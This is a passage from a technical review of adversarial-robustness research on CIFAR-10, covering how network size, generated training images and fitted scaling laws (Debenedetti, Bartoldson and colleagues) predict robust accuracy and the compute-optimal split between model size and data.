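Narrowing the last group reduces compute more clearly. Cutting its width multiplier from 10 to 4, with five blocks in every group, also gave about 54%. This network has 17 million parameters, 63% fewer than the standard one, and uses about 28% less compute per image. All of these tests used the original training images, and a smaller last group may help partly by limiting overfitting. If so, the benefit could shrink in long runs on generated images, where overfitting is much less of a problem.

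Huang and colleagues offered a theoretical reason why size could reduce robustness, as did Wu and colleagues. Both groups derived upper limits on a network's Lipschitz constant that rise with width and depth. Huang's group assumed random weights, and Wu's group assumed weights that stay close to their random starting values. A rising upper limit allows larger networks to be less smooth but doesn't show that they are. Bubeck and Sellke's law gives a lower limit that falls as networks grow, so the two kinds of result are compatible. Wu's group also estimated the constant during training and found that it was generally larger for wider networks.

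### Size and generated data together

Gowal and colleagues varied network size again in their 2021 work on generated data, training three networks of 11 to 267 million parameters with DDPM images. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Network | No generated images | 1 million, 400 epochs | 100 million, 2,000 epochs | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64 | – | 58.50 | 7.86 |
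| WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 | 8.94 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 | 8.96 |

The two WideResNets gained almost the same amount from generated images, although one is more than seven times the size of the other. The larger network led by 2.70 points without generated images, 2.85 with 1 million and 2.72 with 100 million. Over this range, the effects of size and data are additive. ResNet-18 gained about a point less, possibly because it is too small to make full use of the images.

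The last column combines the effects of more images and longer training, because the runs with 100 million images lasted five times as long as those with 1 million. The two results without generated images are also not quite comparable, because the WRN-70-16 result comes from the 2020 study, which used a different learning-rate schedule, while the WRN-28-10 result is an average of ten new runs.

ResNet-18 with 100 million generated images was more robust than WRN-70-16 with none, but that doesn't make it the best use of compute. On the hardware Gowal and colleagues used, 400 epochs took 22 minutes for ResNet-18, 2.5 hours for WRN-28-10 and 6 hours for WRN-70-16. At those speeds, the long ResNet-18 run with 100 million images would take about 1.8 hours. WRN-28-10, trained for 2.5 hours with a million generated images, scored 2.2 points higher.

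The smaller WideResNet needed fewer FLOPs than the larger one to reach a similar result, but more training time. WRN-28-10 reached 63.38% after 2,000 epochs, and WRN-70-16 reached 63.58% after 400. By the FLOP formula, the WRN-28-10 run took 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a third fewer than the 4.2 × 10¹⁹ for WRN-70-16. But it took about 12.5 hours, compared with 6 for the larger network. Each pass through WRN-70-16 takes more than seven times as many FLOPs, but each epoch took only 2.4 times as long, probably because large layers use the processors more fully. On the A100s that Wang and colleagues used, an epoch took 5.8 times as long, so the two runs would have taken about the same time.

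The small network's run also needed more compute to generate images, because its pool held 100 million images instead of 1 million. But a small network needs less compute each time someone runs it after training.

The gap between the WideResNets stayed constant, unlike in Gowal and colleagues' test on mostly Gaussian images. In that test, WRN-70-16 beat ResNet-18 by 17.37 points, and the larger networks improved faster as the training images covered more of the ten classes. DDPM images are much closer to real ones, which may be why the larger WideResNet did not improve faster with them.

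### Changes to the architecture

Changes to architecture have usually made only a small difference for networks trained on tens of millions of generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a modified WideResNet by Peng and colleagues that raised the best CIFAR-10 result from 70.69% to 71.07%. Huang, Chen and Lin trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/2, without their alignment method and reached 71.31% with the same pool size and number of epochs as the 70.69% model.

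Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) reported larger gains from processing the image before it enters the network in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. They add strong random noise and then apply a bilateral filter many times. The filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths the image but keeps its edges. Both steps are used in training and testing, and they take almost no compute. Ten passes of the filter use 3.6 million FLOPs, while one forward pass of WRN-28-10 uses about 10.5 billion.

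Random noise makes robustness harder to measure because the attacker's gradient changes on every pass. Stalder and colleagues therefore also used a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. The last two columns use this stronger test for the networks with the preprocessor. The networks without the preprocessor are not random, so their ordinary AutoAttack results serve for comparison.

| Network | Filter passes, training / testing | Epochs | Generated images | Accuracy without preprocessor (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Gain (points) |
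|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 10 / 50 | 400 | 1 million | 58.28 | 62.36 | 4.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 10 / 50 | 400 | 1 million | 61.60 | 63.68 | 2.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 / 80 | 400 | 1 million | 61.60 | 67.2 | 5.6 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 / 80 | 2,400 | 20 million | 64.40 | 70.9 | 6.5 |
| WRN-82-12 | 20 / 100 | 3,000 | 50 million | 71.41 | 73.00 | 1.6 |

The gain was smaller for the larger networks. With identical settings, it was half as large for WRN-28-10 as for WRN-28-4, and it was smallest for WRN-82-12. The WRN-82-12 comparison is uneven because the result without the preprocessor comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the network on 150 million generated images.

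The gains for WRN-28-10 are probably too high because the baseline runs in the table scored low, at 61.60% and 64.40%. Wang and colleagues got 63.35% and 67.31% with the same network, pool sizes and numbers of epochs. Stalder and colleagues could not explain why their own runs scored lower. Compared with Wang and colleagues' results, the preprocessor with 20 filter passes in training added 3.9 points in the short run and 3.6 in the long one.

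Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that the preprocessor's benefit shrinks as networks and training budgets grow. They suggest that large networks may learn similar filtering on their own if trained long enough, so the preprocessor would mainly save training time. WRN-28-10 with the preprocessor reached 70.9% using about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ training FLOPs, a sixth of what Wang and colleagues used to reach 70.69% with WRN-70-16.

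Some of the improvement may come from hiding useful gradients from the attack. Stalder and colleagues saw signs of this at attack sizes above 8/255. There, the preprocessor's advantage was much smaller under an attack they designed to get around the noise. At the usual limit, the preprocessor still helped under that attack, but a stronger attack could lower the accuracies in the table.

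## Scaling laws fitted to training runs

A scaling law fitted to many training runs predicts performance for combinations of model size and data that nobody has tried, whereas comparing two networks only shows which is better. Two groups have fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

### Accuracy as a power of compute

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets, which took more than ten thousand GPU-hours. They combined four network sizes from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, two activation functions, two losses (TRADES and standard adversarial training), five numbers of attack steps between 1 and 10, and two training lengths. They trained each combination once without synthetic data and once with a million generated images released by Gowal and colleagues.

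They then divided the range of training FLOPs into 19 equal bins, took the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy from each bin, and fitted a curve to those runs:

accuracy = 50.86 · FLOPs^0.01

Accuracy is in percent, and the constant only makes sense if compute is counted in units of roughly a trillion FLOPs. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, so a network at 60% would rise to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute. These figures are rough because an exponent published as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. For a network at 60%, ten times the compute could therefore add between 0.7 and 2.1 points.

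Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with only about five times the compute of the largest runs in this grid. The curve therefore describes the training recipes in the grid rather than adversarial training in general. The grid capped synthetic data at a million images, so extra compute could only go toward larger networks, more attack steps or more passes over the same images.

Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a regression model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings. Synthetic data, the choice of loss and parameter count were the most useful predictors. Without synthetic data, accuracy varied widely with the loss and with whether the weights were averaged over training. With it, those choices mattered less and model size mattered more. This fits the idea that a larger network needs enough data to benefit from its size, although Gowal and colleagues found that generated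 images helped WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 almost equally. The effect of weight averaging is hard to interpret because the runs with averaging lasted 400 epochs and those without it lasted 100.

One result casts doubt on the whole grid. Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58% for WRN-70-16, but Debenedetti and colleagues got only 59.92% when they trained the same setup as part of the grid. They had rebuilt the training code from scratch, and checking it against the released code did not close the gap. The best of their 320 models reached 60.14%. By their own formula, gaining the missing 3.66 points would take nearly 400 times the compute, so undocumented details of the recipe had a larger effect than all the factors in the formula.

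### A grid of model sizes, datasets and generators

Bartoldson and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and varied the network size, the number of images and the image quality. They used eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters. The images came from seven generator settings, five of which were the same EDM model with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 sampling steps. The other two were PFGM++, which is closely related to diffusion models, and EDM with discriminator guidance (DG), in which an extra network steers the sampling towards realistic images. FID ranged from 35.54 for five-step EDM to 1.65 for DG.

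In four of the settings, every network was trained separately on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images. In the other three, the sizes were only 5, 10 and 30 million. The 232 runs used from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs of training compute. They used no real images for training, and nearly every synthetic image appeared once.

The quantity they fitted is not accuracy but the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test images, with β = 5, after a 40-step PGD attack. To turn a predicted loss into an accuracy they used a straight line fitted to the runs on DG images:

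accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

The line fits those runs closely (R² = 0.98). A drop of 0.01 in the loss corresponds to a gain of about 0.75 points in accuracy under PGD.

### The envelope of the training curves

The simplest of their three methods needs no assumption about how model size and data combine. For each generator separately, they plotted the loss of every run against the compute used so far and traced the lowest loss any run had reached at each level of compute. They fitted power laws along this lower envelope to find the best loss for a given compute budget and the model size and number of images that achieve it.

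The method has two drawbacks. The learning rate falls during a run, so a network halfway through a long run generally has a higher loss than one that has finished a run half as long. With only five dataset sizes, the envelope therefore has flat stretches, which Bartoldson and colleagues removed before fitting. The power law for the loss also has no lower limit above zero, so the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows.

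### The additive formula

The second method adds up three sources of loss:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size and the second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and images. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same form in 2022 for language models, in what is known as the Chinchilla study. Bartoldson and colleagues added the dependence on image quality:

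E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε and B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ

They first fitted A, B, E, α and β to the runs on DG images. Then they held those values fixed and fitted ε and ζ to the runs on EDM images made with 7, 10 and 20 steps. The result was

A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16, ζ = −0.28

Doubling the number of images cuts the data term by about 15% (a factor of 2^(−0.23), or 0.85). Doubling the number of parameters has almost the same effect on the size term. Halving either term takes roughly 18 to 20 times as many images or parameters.

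For WRN-70-16 and 100 million DG images, the size term is 0.064, the data term is 0.109 and the irreducible loss is 0.561. The total loss of 0.733 corresponds to an accuracy of 70.8%. Doubling the images to 200 million would lower the loss by 0.016 and raise accuracy by 1.2 points. The irreducible loss makes up more than three quarters of the total, and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce it.

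Because ε is positive and ζ is negative, lower-quality images raise the floor of the loss and shrink the part that more images can remove. The table shows both effects, calculated from the constants.

| FID | Irreducible loss E′ | Data term at 5 million images | Data term at 100 million | Loss removed by the extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hypothetical) | 0.480 | 0.285 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
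| 1.65 | 0.561 | 0.217 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| 2.48 | 0.586 | 0.201 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 6.79 | 0.667 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 14.26 | 0.742 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.066 |

Increasing the number of images from 5 million to 100 million lowers the loss about a third more at an FID of 1.65 than at 6.79. The advantage of better images therefore grows with the length of the run, as it did in the published runs with DDPM and EDM images.

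The formula also predicted the loss well for PFGM++ and six-step EDM, which Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit it. Below roughly two million images, however, it wrongly predicts a lower loss for images with an FID of 1.65 than for perfect ones, because the smaller B′ outweighs the higher floor. No run in the study used so few images.

### When quality limits the use of data

The additive formula fitted poorly once the data included the five-step EDM images, which have an FID of 35.54. The formula assumes that each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the data term, however bad the images are. With very poor images, the loss stops improving much earlier than the formula predicts.

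The third method builds this limit into the data term:

L = A/N^α + ( B/D + (Q · FID)^(κ/β) )^β + E′, with E′ = E + ε · log(1 + FID)

Inside the brackets, B/D shrinks as the number of images grows, but the quality term stays constant. Once B/D is much smaller than the quality term, adding images hardly changes the loss. The fitted constants are A = 6.0, B = 7000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04.

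With these values, the two terms in the brackets are equal at about 0.3 million images for an FID of 35.5, 4 million for 14.3, 28 million for 6.8 and over a billion for 1.65. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because small rounding errors in the constants change them a lot. For the five-step images, going from 5 million to an unlimited number would lower the loss by less than 0.01. The point at which more synthetic data stops helping therefore depends on the generator, and for the best generators it is beyond the amount used in any run so far.

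Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the three methods give similar results. That is reasonable for budgets near those they tested, but the predictions diverge at larger budgets. For PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ FLOPs, the envelope gives a loss of 0.50, the additive formula 0.61 and the quality-limited formula 0.63. These losses correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79% on the paper's line for converting loss to accuracy. The envelope's prediction is below the loss floor in both of the other formulas.

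### A test on other published runs

Wang and colleagues' six long runs of WRN-28-10 are a useful outside test of the additive formula. That network is not among the eight in the study, and its images were generated by EDM with 20 steps, at an FID of 1.82. The table compares the formula's predictions, converted to accuracy, with the PGD accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured.

| Images seen | Predicted accuracy (%) | Measured accuracy (%) |
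|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 64.0 | 64.65 |
| 40 million | 65.7 | 66.61 |
| 60 million | 66.6 | 67.45 |
| 80 million | 67.1 | 68.05 |
| 100 million | 67.6 | 68.32 |
| 120 million | 67.9 | 68.43 |

Every prediction is within a point but slightly low, perhaps because a fifth of the images in those runs were real. From 20 to 80 million images, the formula predicts a gain of 3.2 points, close to the measured 3.4. From 80 to 120 million, it predicts 0.75 points, twice the measured gain of 0.38. This is only one network, and single runs are noisy, but the same kind of slowdown led Bartoldson and colleagues to leave some of their own runs out of the fit.

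### The runs left out of the fit

Bartoldson and colleagues dropped every run that combined a network of fewer than 100 million parameters with a dataset of more than 10 million images and an FID below 10, because small networks underfit large, good datasets. WRN-28-4, for example, ended its longer runs with a higher loss than the formula predicts. They preferred a law for networks that are not trained on far too much data for their size, since most published work uses large networks and comparatively small datasets.

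This rule excludes 12 of the 40 runs on DG images, leaving the four smallest networks with only their runs on 5 and 10 million images. At the compute budget of Wang and colleagues' best run, Bartoldson and colleagues recommend a network of about 79 million parameters, which by the FLOP rule would train on more than 300 million images. But they fitted the law without the runs most like this one, which paired small networks with large, good datasets. Small networks had performed poorly in those runs, and the formula fitted without them favoured smaller networks. Their later test runs are therefore better evidence for the recommendation than the fit is.

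They did check what happens when the excluded runs are put back:

| | A | B | E | α | β | ε | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the excluded runs | 6.69 | 9.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| With them | 7.6 | 9.70 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | −0.25 |

The exclusion barely changes the constants or the recommended network size. With these rounded values, it shrinks from about 93 million parameters to 88 million at Wang and colleagues' budget.

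But stable constants do not mean that the formula fits the restored runs. For WRN-28-4 on 100 million DG images, the formula gives a loss of about 0.83 with either set of constants. An additive formula cannot represent underfitting, because it assigns the same benefit to extra images whatever the size of the network. The fitting method also uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly once errors exceed about 0.1% of the loss being fitted, so a minority of runs that miss by several percent have little influence on the curve.

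A change in training settings may also help explain why those runs fitted badly. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the batch size from 1,024 to 2,048 and cut the learning rate from 0.3 to 0.2 above 10 million images, the same threshold at which the excluded runs begin. If the new settings suited small networks less well, they would account for some of the apparent underfitting.

### Width, quality and loss as single numbers

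In the formula, N reflects both width and depth. The networks with 6, 9 and 20 million parameters all have width 4 and differ only in depth, while the larger ones have width 12 or 16. The exponent α therefore combines the effects of adding layers and widening them.

Merging width and depth into a single parameter count could affect the recommended balance between model size and data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the parameter counts behind the Chinchilla law and refitted it. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the coefficient A but not the exponents. Errors that grew or shrank with model size changed the exponent α, and therefore how the best ratio of data to parameters shifts as compute budgets grow. The small networks in the CIFAR-10 study are all narrow, so any difference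 between the value of width and depth would act like an error that depends on model size.

FID also reduces image quality to a single number. All seven generator settings used to fit the law are diffusion models or close relatives, so the fit does not cover generators that fail differently. In earlier experiments, BigGAN images gave lower robust accuracy than five-step EDM images despite having a much better FID. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), which studies language model pretraining, splits data quality into noise, coverage, repetition and the harm from synthetic text. A law for adversarial training with separate terms for coverage and realism might transfer better between generators, but fitting it would require a wider range of them.

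Using TRADES loss matters less within the tested range, because the loss tracks accuracy closely there. However, "optimal" refers to a particular mix of clean and attacked performance, set by β. A different β would change the constants and might change the best model size. The fit also uses only one dataset and doesn't show which exponents would carry over to larger images.

### How fragile such fits are

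Five constants fitted to a few dozen runs can look more certain than they are. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and only 19 supplied analysis code. Several had dropped inconvenient data points, including the smallest models, early checkpoints and outliers. By that standard, Bartoldson and colleagues reported their procedure well, giving the starting values, the exclusion rule and the refit.

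Li and colleagues also refitted laws to three collections of language-model runs, changing one decision at a time. Leaving out the largest models substantially changed the recommended ratio of data to parameters, as did training every model with the same learning rate instead of the best one for its size. Bartoldson and colleagues chose the learning rate by dataset size but not by model size, so the choice of learning rate could affect their law too.

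The range of ratios in the data also affected the fitted optimum. At large budgets, Li and colleagues' optimum was below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs above 22. The CIFAR-10 fit does not show this pattern. After the exclusions, its runs had at most 1.7 images per parameter, but its optimum for Wang and colleagues' budget is about 4, which is an extrapolation.

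*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) explains why the range of data-to-parameter ratios matters most when α and β are nearly equal, as they are here, at 0.24 and 0.23. If every run has the same ratio, the size term and the data term shrink at nearly the same rate, and no fitting method can separate their contributions to the improvement. In the paper's experiments with small language models, designs that varied size and data independently gave better predictions of held-out runs in 97.3% of comparisons. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the two independently, and their ratios span a hundredfold range even after the exclusions, so their design avoids the worst of this problem.

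Another difficulty is finding the constants. The usual method starts an optimizer called L-BFGS from a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested this method on four published sets of language-model runs. With five starting values for each of the five constants, it returned fits that were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible ones. They then looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

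Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the additive formula with the same loss and optimizer, again trying five starting values per constant. Nobody has published the range of constants that fit their data equally well. For the quality-limited formula, they tried a much narrower range of starting values, with 6,500, 7,000 and 7,500 for B and 5, 6 and 7 for A. The reported fit, B = 7000.0 and A = 6.0, matches the middle starting values. The optimizer may have barely changed these two constants, in which case they are closer to assumptions than to measurements.

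This matters more the further one extends the curve. The largest run in the main grid used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest later run used about six times as much compute, which is a modest extrapolation. A prediction for 10²⁵ FLOPs extends the curve 40,000-fold, much further than the 300-fold extension at which Mlodozeniec and Frei found such large disagreements.

### Why the two studies differ in tone

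Debenedetti and colleagues warned against relying on more compute, while Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling law to find more efficient training settings and set a new record. They agree on the main point, though, as neither group thinks that scaling alone can bring current methods to human-level robustness. Kailkhura is an author of both papers.

The two scaling laws predict different gains from added compute. In the additive formula, ten times the compute, divided optimally, cuts the sum of the size and data terms by about 24%. With DG images, raising the budget from 4 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs would add nearly 5 points of accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues' curve gives 1.4 points for a tenfold increase at a similar scale.

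Most of that difference probably comes from the images. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images, from an older generator, while Bartoldson and colleagues could use up to 100 million fresh ones. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that robust accuracy rose faster with compute when synthetic data was available, and they recommended more research on generating it. Their curve also covers every use of compute at once, including attack steps, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 10 and could study a narrower question.

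### Later work

No one appears to have refitted the law to new adversarial training runs. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 review of networks with guaranteed robustness, still cites Bartoldson and colleagues' law and record as current. The closest later studies fit laws for other quantities or other kinds of network.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, studied networks whose output never changes by more than their input does. For these networks, one can prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, called certified accuracy, without running an attack. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept compute constant by using more epochs for smaller subsets. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy against input changes of limited Euclidean length. More compute on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

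Five points per doubling is far more than the 1.2 points in the example above. But Prach and Lampert started from a fraction of 50,000 images, and early doublings also bring larger gains under a power law. When they added up to a million generated images, the gains eventually faded if the network stayed the same size. They suspected that the lower quality of generated images also contributed. If network size is the main cause, data and size interact, which the additive formula omits.

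*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2% lower attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4% lower one. This difference doesn't necessarily contradict the additive formula, whose two exponents are almost equal, because the 36 models came from supervised, self-supervised and contrastive training rather than a common adversarial recipe, and they differ in much more than size and data. Some models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on far larger collections.

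For language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the adversarial training compute needed to push an attack's success rate below 10% as a function of model size. The fit estimates the compute required for a set level of robustness, instead of predicting robustness from a given amount of compute.

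## Dividing a compute budget: predictions and test runs

A fitted loss formula predicts the best network size and number of training images for any compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out this split for their additive formula. They then trained five more networks at sizes chosen using their scaling laws, and one set a new CIFAR-10 record.

### Deriving the best split

By the rule FLOPs = 7822 · N · D, a budget fixes the product of model size and images seen. Call that product C, so C = FLOPs/7822 and D = C/N. Substituting this into the additive formula leaves N as the only unknown:

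L(N) = A/N^α + B′ · (N/C)^β + E′

As N grows, the first term falls because the network is larger, and the second rises because the budget pays for fewer images. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which means

α · A/N^α = β · B′/D^β

At this point, adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss by as much as giving up 1% of the images raises it. Solving for the two quantities gives

N* = G · C^a and D* = C^b / G

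with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB′)^(1/(α + β)). The irreducible loss E′ has no effect on the split.

Bartoldson and colleagues report a = 0.48 and b = 0.52, so with ten times the compute, the best network is 3.0 times as large and trains on 3.3 times as many images. Model size and data should grow at about the same rate because the two fitted exponents, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, are almost equal. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the same rule for any loss of this form.

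The Chinchilla study found a nearly equal split for language models, and *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) found one for networks that analyse particle-physics data. In the physics case, the nearly equal split appeared only with larger datasets and with training settings tuned for each scale. The CIFAR-10 exponents could also depend on dataset size and tuning.

### Poor images favour larger networks

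The envelope method, which fits a separate power law for each generator, gives a less even split when the images are bad. For five-step EDM images, with an FID of 35.54, the exponents are 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data. With ten times the compute, the network should be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as many images. For PFGM++ images, with an FID of 1.76, the exponents are 0.56 and 0.43.

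Some of this shift may come from the experiment's design. The five-step datasets stopped at 30 million images and the PFGM++ datasets at 100 million. The envelope has to end at the largest network on the largest dataset, because no other run used as much compute. A straight line from the smallest run to the largest would give a model-size exponent of 0.69 for the five-step data and 0.57 for PFGM++, close to the fitted values. Image quality probably matters as well, since the exponents were closer to one half for six-step images, which also stopped at 30 million.

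In the additive formula, image quality changes G but not the exponents. The table shows the best split at the compute budget of the earlier record holder, the WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained on 100 million images. It uses the published constants, which are rounded.

| FID | Best model size (parameters) | Best number of images seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hypothetical) | 52 million | 513 million |
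| 1.65 | 93 million | 287 million |
| 6.79 | 177 million | 151 million |
| 14.26 | 264 million | 101 million |

The last row is almost exactly the split that Wang and colleagues used, but their images had an FID of 1.82, and by this formula their network size is optimal for much worse images.

The three methods disagree more as budgets grow. If compute rises 100,000-fold, the network size that the envelope method recommends for PFGM++ images grows 2.5 times as much as the size the additive formula recommends. At low budgets, the quality-limited formula splits compute much as the additive formula does. At high budgets, it assigns most additional compute to model size, because it predicts that adding imperfect images eventually stops helping. For perfect images, this shift disappears and the exponents are 0.47 and 0.53.

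### The earlier record's budget

The earlier record had 267 million parameters, so C is 267 million times 100 million, or 2.67 × 10¹⁶. At an FID of 1.65, G is about 0.852, and

N* = 0.852 × (2.67 × 10¹⁶)^0.4894 ≈ 93 million

which leaves enough compute for about 287 million images. The next table compares this with other ways to spend the same budget. The accuracies are under PGD and come from the paper's line for converting loss to accuracy.

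| Parameters | Images seen | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 million | 574 million | 0.7304 | 71.0 |
| 79 million | 338 million | 0.7283 | 71.2 |
| 93 million | 287 million | 0.7282 | 71.2 |
| 178 million | 150 million | 0.7302 | 71.0 |
| 267 million | 100 million | 0.7333 | 70.8 |

The optimum is very flat. Any network between about 60 and 150 million parameters comes within 0.001 of the lowest loss, a difference equivalent to less than 0.1 points of accuracy. A network half or twice the best size loses less than 0.2 points, and the network that set the earlier record, at 2.9 times the best size, loses about 0.4.

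Bartoldson and colleagues put the optimum at 79 million parameters, not 93 million. Rounding could explain the gap, since using their published exponent of 0.48 instead of 0.4894 lowers the result to 65 million. The choice hardly matters, because the predicted losses at 79 and 93 million differ by about 0.0001.

### The test runs

The five test networks had between 79 and 366 million parameters. For each budget, Bartoldson and colleagues picked a size between the recommendations of at least two of their methods. They used up to 100 million unique generated images from each of their three best generator settings. In every run but one, they mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones.

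The table shows four of these runs below the earlier record. The predictions come from the additive formula at an FID of 1.65, minus one point for the usual gap between PGD and AutoAttack. The paper lists most networks and datasets separately, so some pairings are inferred from the stated budgets and by elimination. Stalder and colleagues used the WRN-82-12 score as their baseline.

| Network | Parameters | Images seen | Real images in the mix | Training FLOPs | Predicted AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Measured (%) |
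|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (earlier record) | 267 million | 100 million | 1 in 5 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 69.8 | 70.69 |
| WRN-82-12 | 178 million | 150 million | 1 in 8 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.0 | 71.41 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 349 million | 1 in 8 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 70.2 | 71.59 |
| WRN-82-16 | 316 million | 300 million | None | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 1 in 8 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 72.6 | 73.71 |

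WRN-82-8 scored 0.9 points higher than the earlier record with less than a third of the parameters and about the same compute. The formula predicted a gain of only 0.4 points. The extra half point could come from any of several other differences between the two runs. Wang and colleagues used 50 million unique images from one generator, while WRN-82-8 trained on 300 million unique images from three. The share of real images and the learning rate also differed.

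A fairer comparison is between WRN-82-12 and WRN-82-8, which the same group trained on the same kind of mixture with nearly equal compute. WRN-82-8, the smaller network, scored 0.18 points higher, as the formula predicts. The exact match is partly luck, because repeated runs in this field vary by about 0.12 points. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the smaller network is much worse.

The three CIFAR-10 runs at this budget all used networks with at least 79 million parameters, so they can't show where shrinking the network starts to hurt. The usual way to find that point is to train networks of many sizes at one budget and plot loss against size. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, each such plot is a shallow parabola with the best size at the bottom. The CIFAR-10 runs cover only the right-hand side of the curve, where networks are larger than the best size.

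The fifth test network, WRN-58-12, has 122 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the earlier record's robustness with 20% less compute, and that budget is enough to train this network on 175 million images. The additive formula predicts a loss of 0.7333 for that run, the same as for the earlier record.

The synthetic-only run is the cleanest test of the additive formula, because the runs used to fit that formula also included no real images. It scored 71.7%, almost exactly as predicted, using three times as many images as any of those runs. It cannot test the quality-limited formula, because it was one of the runs used to fit it. Bartoldson and colleagues presented the result as the first time a network trained only on synthetic images, each seen once, had beaten the earlier record. If the network was WRN-82-16, it needed about 3.5 times the earlier record's compute to gain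 one percentage point.

WRN-82-8, which trained partly on real images, did almost as well as the synthetic-only run with less than a third of the compute. All four runs with real images scored between 0.9 and 1.4 points above the prediction, while the synthetic-only run did not. The 50,000 real images therefore seem to add about a point, even though WRN-82-8 saw each of them roughly 870 times. Under the additive formula, gaining that point through scale alone would take more than twice the compute.

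The new record, WRN-94-16, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It processed 500 million images, including 300 million unique synthetic ones, and used nearly seven times the compute of the earlier record. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points from WRN-82-8 to WRN-94-16, compared with a predicted 2.4.

This run supports the predicted return on compute more than the predicted split. For the same budget, the additive formula gives an optimal split of about 240 million parameters and 770 million images, more than twice the 300 million unique images that the group had from its three best generator settings. The predicted losses for that split and the one used differ by less than 0.001, so the record would probably have been about the same with either.

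### Trading model size for data

The best network for a training budget may still be inconveniently large to use. One can instead train a smaller network on more images until it reaches the same loss. Suppose the smaller network has ω_N times the optimal number of parameters. Setting its predicted loss equal to the optimal loss gives the factor by which the data must grow:

ω_D = [ 1 − (ω_N^(−α) − 1) · (A/N*^α) / (B′/D*^β) ]^(−1/β)

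When the network shrinks, the size term grows by the fraction ω_N^(−α) − 1. The data term has to fall by the same absolute amount, and the final exponent converts that fall into a number of images.

At the optimum, the size term divided by the data term always equals β/α, so the trade-off depends only on the two exponents and is the same at every budget and image quality. For half the parameters, ω_N^(−α) is 1.181, the bracket is 0.827 and ω_D is 2.29.

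| Size relative to the optimum | Images needed | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.3 times as many | 14% |
| 1/3 | 4.4 times as many | 47% |
| 1/4 | 7.9 times as many | 97% |
| Below about 1/20 | No number is enough | – |

Bartoldson and colleagues report that halving the network's size takes about 10% more compute, slightly less than the rounded constants imply. Further cuts soon require much more compute. Below about a twentieth of the best size, the loss from the network's limited capacity exceeds the entire reducible loss at the optimum, so even unlimited data can't make up the difference.

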